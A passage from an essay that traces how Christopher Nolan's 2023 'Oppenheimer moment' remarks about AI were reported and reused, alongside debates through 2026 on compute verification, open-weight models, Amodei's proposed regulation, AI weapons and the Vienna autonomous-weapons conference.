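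But a satellite can't see what the chips are computing. In March 2023, before any of Nolan's interviews, Yonadav Shavit proposed a way round this in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model in its memory, and the developer would keep a record of the training run. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and repeat parts of the training to check that the fingerprints matched the record. Governments would also have to track chip sales so that nobody could build up a secret stock.

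This is close to what inspectors do with uranium, but it remains a proposal. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports that about 1,337 AI company employees signed a 2026 statement asking the United States to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Their request suggests that the tools were not ready.

Nolan's claim is much stronger once a model exists. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run them without a gigawatt of power. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average, and the gap was still a matter of months in 2026. A treaty on giant training runs would therefore gain little time unless it also covered the release of the trained models. After an open release, a developer cannot take back a dangerous model or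 stop users from removing its safeguards, but closed release leaves a few companies in control of the technology and outsiders dependent on what those companies choose to show them.

### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

The best test so far of Nolan's suspicion came on 30 November 2026, when Amodei outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and "pacing the frontier". According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), the speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Amodei also suggested letting the government block training or release.

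David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called this "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argued that a large laboratory with one family of models can absorb the fixed costs of audits, but a firm with many small custom models can't. This is a good objection to a law that covers everyone, but a much weaker one to a law that covers only frontier companies. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes the proposal as the second kind, although a start-up trying to reach the frontier would still face the costs. VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models too, especially ones that people can download and alter.

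It is harder to call Amodei "disingenuous" than it was to call the companies of 2023 that. He has named specific rules that would bind his own company, and he says that Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks, which is a real but small sacrifice. But Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei first called for a slowdown in September. Amodei also believes that his company can move the industry towards safer practices, and that it can do this better if it is in the lead. He may well be sincere, but a chief executive would find it hard to give up the belief that his own company's success makes the world safer.

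Sincerity is the wrong test of a law, because a company's honesty doesn't determine whether the rule it proposes is a good one or just happens to suit the company. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) takes a position close to Nolan's in 2023, arguing that AI needs regulation and that Anthropic and OpenAI should not design it. So far nobody has designed it. On 29 September the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves, and VandeHei and Allen report that there were still no new laws by 2 December.

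## How the remarks spread and what became of the phrase, 2023 to 2026

### From a report to a warning

Fox News published the phrase before the New York panel. Thayer's *'Oppenheimer' director Christopher Nolan says AI in film carries ‘responsibilities’* quoted Nolan as saying that many AI researchers "refer to it as the Oppenheimer moment", and a repost of the article is timestamped 14 July 2023. In this version, the researchers look back and ask "what could have been done differently?" Thayer presented the remarks as a comment on AI in the entertainment industry.

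Most readers saw the phrase in reports of the panel, where headline writers had usually changed it. Variety's headline seems to have started this. *‘Terrifying Possibilities’ as AI Reaches ‘Oppenheimer Moment’* (Levy, 2023) is apparently a reprint of Variety's report under the same headline. Nolan had said that researchers use the phrase about themselves, but the headline states as fact that AI has reached such a moment. That makes little sense in his terms, because only the people who make a technology can face up to their responsibility for it.

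Other outlets then presented the researchers' view, as Nolan had reported it, as his own warning. Rolling Stone UK wrote that he "warns that AI is reaching" the moment, and CGTN, the Chinese state broadcaster, wrote that he "warns of AI reaching" it. GameSpot's headline, *Chris Nolan Talks "Terrifying Possibilities" Of AI*, leaves out the researchers. Syfy, which had someone in the room, still attributed the moment to "AI innovators", but its headline also omits that this was Nolan's account of them.

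News outlets also changed what Nolan had called "terrifying". He had used the word about people hiding behind AI to escape responsibility, but CGTN reported that he found the AI boom terrifying, and Euronews wrote of AI's "terrifying" influence in Hollywood. Euronews had some excuse, since Nolan had connected the strikes with accountability, but the sentence after "terrifying" was about defence.

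Nolan's conditional statement came to read as a forecast mostly because outlets cut the quotation short. CGTN and Quartz both ended it at the prediction that AI would be in charge of nuclear weapons, just before Nolan explained that the danger lay in treating the AI as separate from its users. Quartz also described the experts he had met as "petrified" that AI would get out of hand, whereas in the first-hand reports they were asking what their duties were.

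Even *Christopher Nolan wants Oppenheimer to be a cautionary tale for Silicon Valley*, which kept the condition, gets Oppenheimer wrong. Its summary line says he regretted his innovation because he "failed to consider its ramifications", which makes him easier to forgive. But he had considered them in June 1945, as head of the scientists' advisory panel, and had recommended using the bomb.

### The film's first week

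Sam Altman posted that he had hoped *Oppenheimer* would inspire a generation of children to become physicists, but that it "really missed the mark on that", according to NDTV's *Open AI CEO Feels 'Oppenheimer' Failed To Inspire Children To Be Physicists* (2023). He thought *The Social Network*, the 2010 film about the founding of Facebook, had managed to do this for start-up founders. Elon Musk replied, "Indeed." Neither post addressed Nolan's remarks about their industry.

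As one user pointed out, *The Social Network* shows clever people behaving selfishly and getting ahead anyway. Altman's example therefore counts against his argument, because if an unflattering film about Mark Zuckerberg could inspire people to become founders, one about Oppenheimer could presumably inspire people to become physicists.

Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, whose software American military and intelligence agencies use, gave a much fuller response. The *New York Times* published his essay, *Our Oppenheimer Moment* (Karp, 2023), on 25 July, four days after the film opened. The essay never mentions the film, and the phrase appears only in the headline, which an editor may have written. The newspaper connected the two in a newsletter, where *Not everyone is against A.I. weapons research* (Ashkenas, 2023) introduced the essay by describing a late-night screening of *Oppenheimer*.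 Fortune (2023) listed Karp and Nolan together among the people drawing the parallel.

Karp argues for building AI weapons, as his subtitle, "The Creation of A.I. Weapons", suggests. He grants that fears about AI are "not unjustified", and he wants guardrails on its ability to connect itself to power grids, military networks and air traffic control. But he rejects a pause because America's adversaries "will proceed". He borrows the game theorist Thomas Schelling's idea that the power to hurt is bargaining power. A country negotiates well when it can credibly threaten force, and Karp thinks such force will increasingly depend on software. He therefore criticises engineers who will improve the placement of advertisements but won't write software for the Marines, and he cites staff protests at Google in 2018 and Microsoft in 2019. He discloses his own interest, saying that Palantir's products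 help select targets.

Karp quotes Schelling as saying that violence has to be anticipated if it is to coerce anyone, which fits awkwardly with Karp's own argument. An enemy can see a nuclear test, but Karp calls AI's capabilities "far less visible", so it is unclear how they would deter. He ends with the 1939 letter in which Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard urged President Roosevelt to look into an atomic bomb, and he takes it as a model for acting quickly now. This is a selective use of the history, because it leaves out that six years later Szilard was collecting signatures against dropping the bomb on Japan. Karp went further in early 2025, when The Free Press published his call for a new Manhattan Project run jointly by the government and the technology industry.

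Senator Edward Markey used the same history for the opposite purpose. On the day the film opened, Roll Call's *‘Oppenheimer’ sparks nuclear debate. Will Congress join in?* (2023) reported that Kai Bird had endorsed Markey's bill to keep AI from launching nuclear weapons. In a Scientific American essay on 27 July, *Oppenheimer Offers Us a Fresh Warning of AI’s Danger*, Markey argued that the United States had ignored Oppenheimer's advice to control the bomb jointly with its worst enemies and had instead "fired the starting gun" of the arms race. He asked Congress to pass his nuclear bill and others on children's privacy and algorithmic transparency. His history is one-sided too, because the Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control in 1946. But his proposals would restrict AI companies, so the comparison with Oppenheimer need not serve their interests.

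Roll Call also quotes Oppenheimer's 1953 statement that the growth of America's atomic programme, "though natural technically, is not inevitable", and would not have happened if Congress had refused the money. This supports Markey's argument better than anything in his own essay. Altman's favourite paraphrase of Oppenheimer, that technology happens because it is possible, omits this view.

### Flattery, greed and remorse

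Theodore Kim, a computer scientist at Yale, and Shelly Lesher, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin–La Crosse, thought the comparison flattered the AI industry. In *No, AI is most certainly not the new Manhattan Project*, they accuse the industry's executives of borrowing the prestige of physics. They call AI "the Manhattan Project of greed", writing that venture capitalists and hedge fund managers are behind it, whereas many of the wartime scientists were Jewish refugees trying to beat Hitler to the bomb.

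Kim and Lesher propose Edward Teller, the physicist most closely associated with the hydrogen bomb, as a better match for the executives. Teller wanted ever larger bombs, as the companies want ever larger language models, and he promised that the bombs would bring great benefits. His Project Plowshare included plans to create a harbour in Alaska by detonating hydrogen bombs. Kim and Lesher compare Oppenheimer instead to the ethics researchers whom Google forced out after they tried to publish a paper on the dangers of large language models. Google said the researchers had broken its rules on publication, which Kim and Lesher liken to the government's flimsy charge that Oppenheimer had concealed a contact.

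This is a good criticism of Altman's remarks about ambition, and including Teller is useful. The criticism is weaker against Nolan, who was asking what the makers of a technology owe other people. They owe at least as much if they are doing it for money. Kim and Lesher also oversimplify the wartime motives, since nearly everyone at Los Alamos kept working after Germany surrendered in May 1945.

Their weakest argument concerns self-improvement. A technologist had said that AI differs from the bomb because "nukes don't make stronger nukes", and they reply that an atomic explosion does set off a hydrogen bomb. But the first bomb only ignites the second, whereas an AI system can help design its successor. Amodei's plan of November 2026 would slow that process down.

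Emily Gorcenski, who trained as an aerospace engineer, was more troubled by how people use Oppenheimer's remorse. In *Oppenheimer and AI*, she says she has often heard weapons builders recite his line about becoming Death, the destroyer of worlds. "Oppenheimer felt bad so we don't have to," she writes. On this view, a researcher who announces an Oppenheimer moment may be expressing guilt so that the work can continue. Hinton is a partial counterexample because he left Google, though only after he had done the work.

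Gorcenski dismisses the idea that superintelligent AI will wipe out humanity. She fears instead lost jobs, a degraded culture and a privately controlled system that nobody understands. She notes that the European Union was regulating AI without waiting for "a leading scientist to have a crisis of conscience". She cites medicine as a field where ethics works, with formal rules that restrain researchers, but adds that it took Nazi experiments and the Tuskegee syphilis study to produce those rules. If she is right, the feelings of AI researchers matter much less than Nolan suggested.

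In *Beyond the cinematic feat*, the nuclear security researchers Cruvinel Santiago and Rand (2024) turn the charge of avoiding responsibility against the film itself. They object to a scene in which soldiers collect the finished bombs from Los Alamos. Oppenheimer starts to advise an officer on the height of the explosion, and the officer tells him, "we'll take it from here." The researchers argue that audiences could wrongly conclude that the scientists had no part in how the military used the bomb. The objection is uncomfortable for Nolan, who spent the summer of 2023 complaining about people who separate a technology from whoever made it. In his defence, the film's Oppenheimer plainly doesn't believe in that separation, and tells Truman that he has blood on his own hands.

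Cruvinel Santiago and Rand also feared that the film would attract to science young people who think they can ignore its military uses, while Altman had feared it would attract nobody. All three were guessing, since neither Altman's post nor the article offered evidence about audiences.

### Nolan in Washington

In November 2023 Nolan appeared at events held by two organisations that Oppenheimer's generation had founded. On 6 November he was the keynote speaker at the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Conversations Before Midnight* (2023), an online gathering that offered AI as a topic for the smaller discussions afterwards. On 15 November, at the Hamilton Hotel in Washington, he accepted a Public Service Award from the Federation of American Scientists (2023), which atomic scientists set up in 1945. The Federation, which had never before given an award for cinema, praised him for bringing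 the threat of nuclear weapons back into public discussion. There was no mention of AI in his citation, but the Federation also honoured Alondra Nelson, partly for her work on AI governance at the White House.

Nolan praised scientists in his speech, saying that science is "proud to say when it's wrong" and that nobody else on earth works that way. He was much warmer about scientists than about technology companies, which may help explain why he trusted what researchers told him about their Oppenheimer moment but laughed at the idea that Silicon Valley felt the same.

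Two senators received awards that night for a law subsidising American chip-making. Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, left for a late vote, while Todd Young, a Republican, stayed to talk about emerging global threats. *Christopher Nolan on the Promise and Peril of Technology*, Andersen's interview for *The Atlantic*, reports that Nolan "briefly jousted" with Young on stage about regulating AI. It doesn't give either man's position, and the Federation's account leaves out the exchange. Young and Schumer were among the four senators leading the Senate's work on AI. In May 2024 the four published a roadmap that asked for $32 billion a year for AI research and left most of the rules to other committees.

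Andersen met Nolan the next day and asked why he had never made a film about AI. Nolan said that his brother Jonathan had covered the subject in the television series *Westworld* and *Person of Interest*, and that Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* "kind of says everything there is to say" about it. He also said that his films "are not didactic" and aren't meant to convey specific messages about society. In July, however, he had told Chuck Todd what he wanted Silicon Valley to learn from *Oppenheimer*. A director can hope a film teaches something without writing the script around that lesson, but the publicity had made *Oppenheimer* sound more didactic than he intended.

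Nolan's best remarks in the interview were about how Oppenheimer justified himself. Nolan thought Oppenheimer had believed that people would not understand the bomb until someone used it, and he called this "a pretty extreme rationalization". He also thought very clever people can talk themselves into almost any conclusion. Altman defends releasing each new OpenAI system with a milder version of the same argument, that society can adapt to AI only by living with it. Nolan did not draw this parallel, and it is imperfect because a chatbot's release, unlike the bombing of Hiroshima, can be reversed.

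Nolan was also impatient with the idea that Teller would have finished the bomb if Oppenheimer had not. "That's parallel-universe stuff," he said, because in this universe Oppenheimer did it. He was talking about Oppenheimer's importance, but his answer applies equally to Hinton's consolation that somebody else would have done his work.

After the film's release, Nolan's comments on AI began to turn towards cinema. SlashFilm's *Christopher Nolan Says AI Could Not Have Predicted Oppenheimer's Success* describes him using interviews to defend original ideas, citing the success of his own three-hour film about physicists as evidence.

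### The phrase without Nolan

The most prominent official use of the phrase came in April 2024, seven weeks after *Oppenheimer* won the Academy Award for best picture. Austria's foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, used it when he opened a conference in Vienna on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person deciding on each attack. "This is the Oppenheimer moment of our generation," he said, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strong Support at Conference for ‘Killer Robot’ Regulation*. *AI takes center stage in target selection and strikes in Ukraine* (Tirone, 2024) reported that algorithms were already helping military planners choose targets in Ukraine and Gaza.

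Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for a ban on autonomous weapons, counted 144 states at the conference. The organisers used the phrase in their closing summary, which Dawn's *Vienna conference urges regulation of AI weapons* quotes. Participants called for an international legal instrument, but governments still had no such treaty in December 2026.

Nolan had used the phrase for researchers examining their own consciences. Schallenberg applied it to governments, which he thought were running out of time for prevention. His version is arguably more practical, because governments can sign a treaty, while a scientist who resigns can be replaced.

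In March 2026 Erik Torenberg of Andreessen Horowitz, a firm that invests in AI and defence companies, used the phrase to argue that the maker of a technology should have no part in deciding how it is used. He was writing about a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. *AI's Oppenheimer Moment* (Torenberg, 2026) begins with the scene in which Truman tells Oppenheimer that people in Hiroshima care who dropped the bomb, not who built it.

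He then imagines that a private company called McBombalds, which sells fast food and weapons, has built the bomb in 1945. Its chief executive, Oppenheimer, offers to stage a public demonstration for Japanese observers and to sell Truman a bomb with a switch that disarms it over cities. McBombalds would keep its own arsenal without that restriction. Torenberg concedes that the right response for Truman is not obvious. But he argues that if Amodei is right that AI is as momentous as nuclear weapons, then Amodei is asking for the same privilege as McBombalds. Torenberg admits that the American government will not always be the most responsible steward, but says critics must explain why someone else deserves the power.

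That demand is fair, because voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic. But the story depends on McBombalds being the only seller, whereas the Pentagon could go to other AI companies, and a supplier that refuses one kind of work has not taken over defence policy. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, not a burger company, proposed the demonstration in the Franck Report. Truman's line also proves less than Torenberg wants, because the man who drops a bomb and the person who builds it can both be responsible. Nolan had wanted to hold accountable both the person "programming" the AI and the person "wielding" it.

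In 2023 Gardels had worried about "the other Oppenheimer moment", in which Washington would turn on Altman, as it had turned on Oppenheimer, for wanting to cooperate with China. But in January 2025 Altman stood beside President Trump at the White House to announce a huge data-centre project, and in this dispute the government fell out with Amodei instead, over limits on his product.

By then journalists were using Oppenheimer's name to describe a person's role. RealClearBooks' *The Oppenheimer of AI* (June 2026) reviewed a history of the AI industry by Sebastian Mallaby, who concludes that competition has overridden earlier promises about safety.

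### Nolan in 2026

Nolan talked about AI again in July 2026 while promoting *The Odyssey*, and this time he was mostly cheerful. *Christopher Nolan Says AI Is Hitting at 'Exactly the Wrong Time'* (Lindsay, 2026) reports his view that the technology had reached film-making just as young people were rejecting it. Nolan was by then president of the Directors Guild of America, so he was also speaking as the head of a union whose members' jobs were at stake.

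Nolan gave his fullest answer to the French YouTube channel Hugo Décrypte. GamesRadar+'s *As several AI versions of The Odyssey emerge* quotes him calling AI a Trojan horse made of glass, one "that everybody knows the Greeks are inside". He said he had never seen a technology advance so fast and be "so completely rejected by the public", and he was pleased that people his children's age dismissed AI videos as "slop". He thought people should be sceptical of the technology and of "the motives of the people giving it to us".

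Nolan was as suspicious of technology companies' motives as he had been in 2023, when he accused them of asking for rules they did not expect to get. But he had then wanted somebody to hold them to account, and he now seemed to be relying on the public to see through them. That may work for films, because nobody has to watch an AI-generated *Odyssey*, but it doesn't protect someone whom an AI system selects as a military target. He was also wrong about the public rejecting AI. ChatGPT alone had about 800 million weekly users by October 2025, so a great many people had seen through the companies and used their products anyway.

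Nolan's film treats the Trojan horse more severely. NTI's *Is Christopher Nolan still telling the story of Oppenheimer in The Odyssey?*, from a group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, points out that his Odysseus cannot live with having thought of the horse. The essay interprets this as the reckoning with guilt that *Oppenheimer* never gave its hero. It is about nuclear weapons and does not mention AI, but Odysseus resembles the researchers Nolan described in 2023 more closely than anything Nolan said about AI that July does.

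On 31 July 2026, three years after the panel, TechRadar made Nolan's remark its quote of the day, though he had not repeated it. The headline of *Quote of the day by The Odyssey director Chris Nolan* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) puts a paraphrase in quotation marks and presents it as a comment on "the scale of change AI will bring", but Nolan had been talking about scientists' obligations to other people. The summary below the headline says he sees the emergence of AI as similar to early work on nuclear fission, whereas in WIRED he had used fission to show how AI differs from the bomb.
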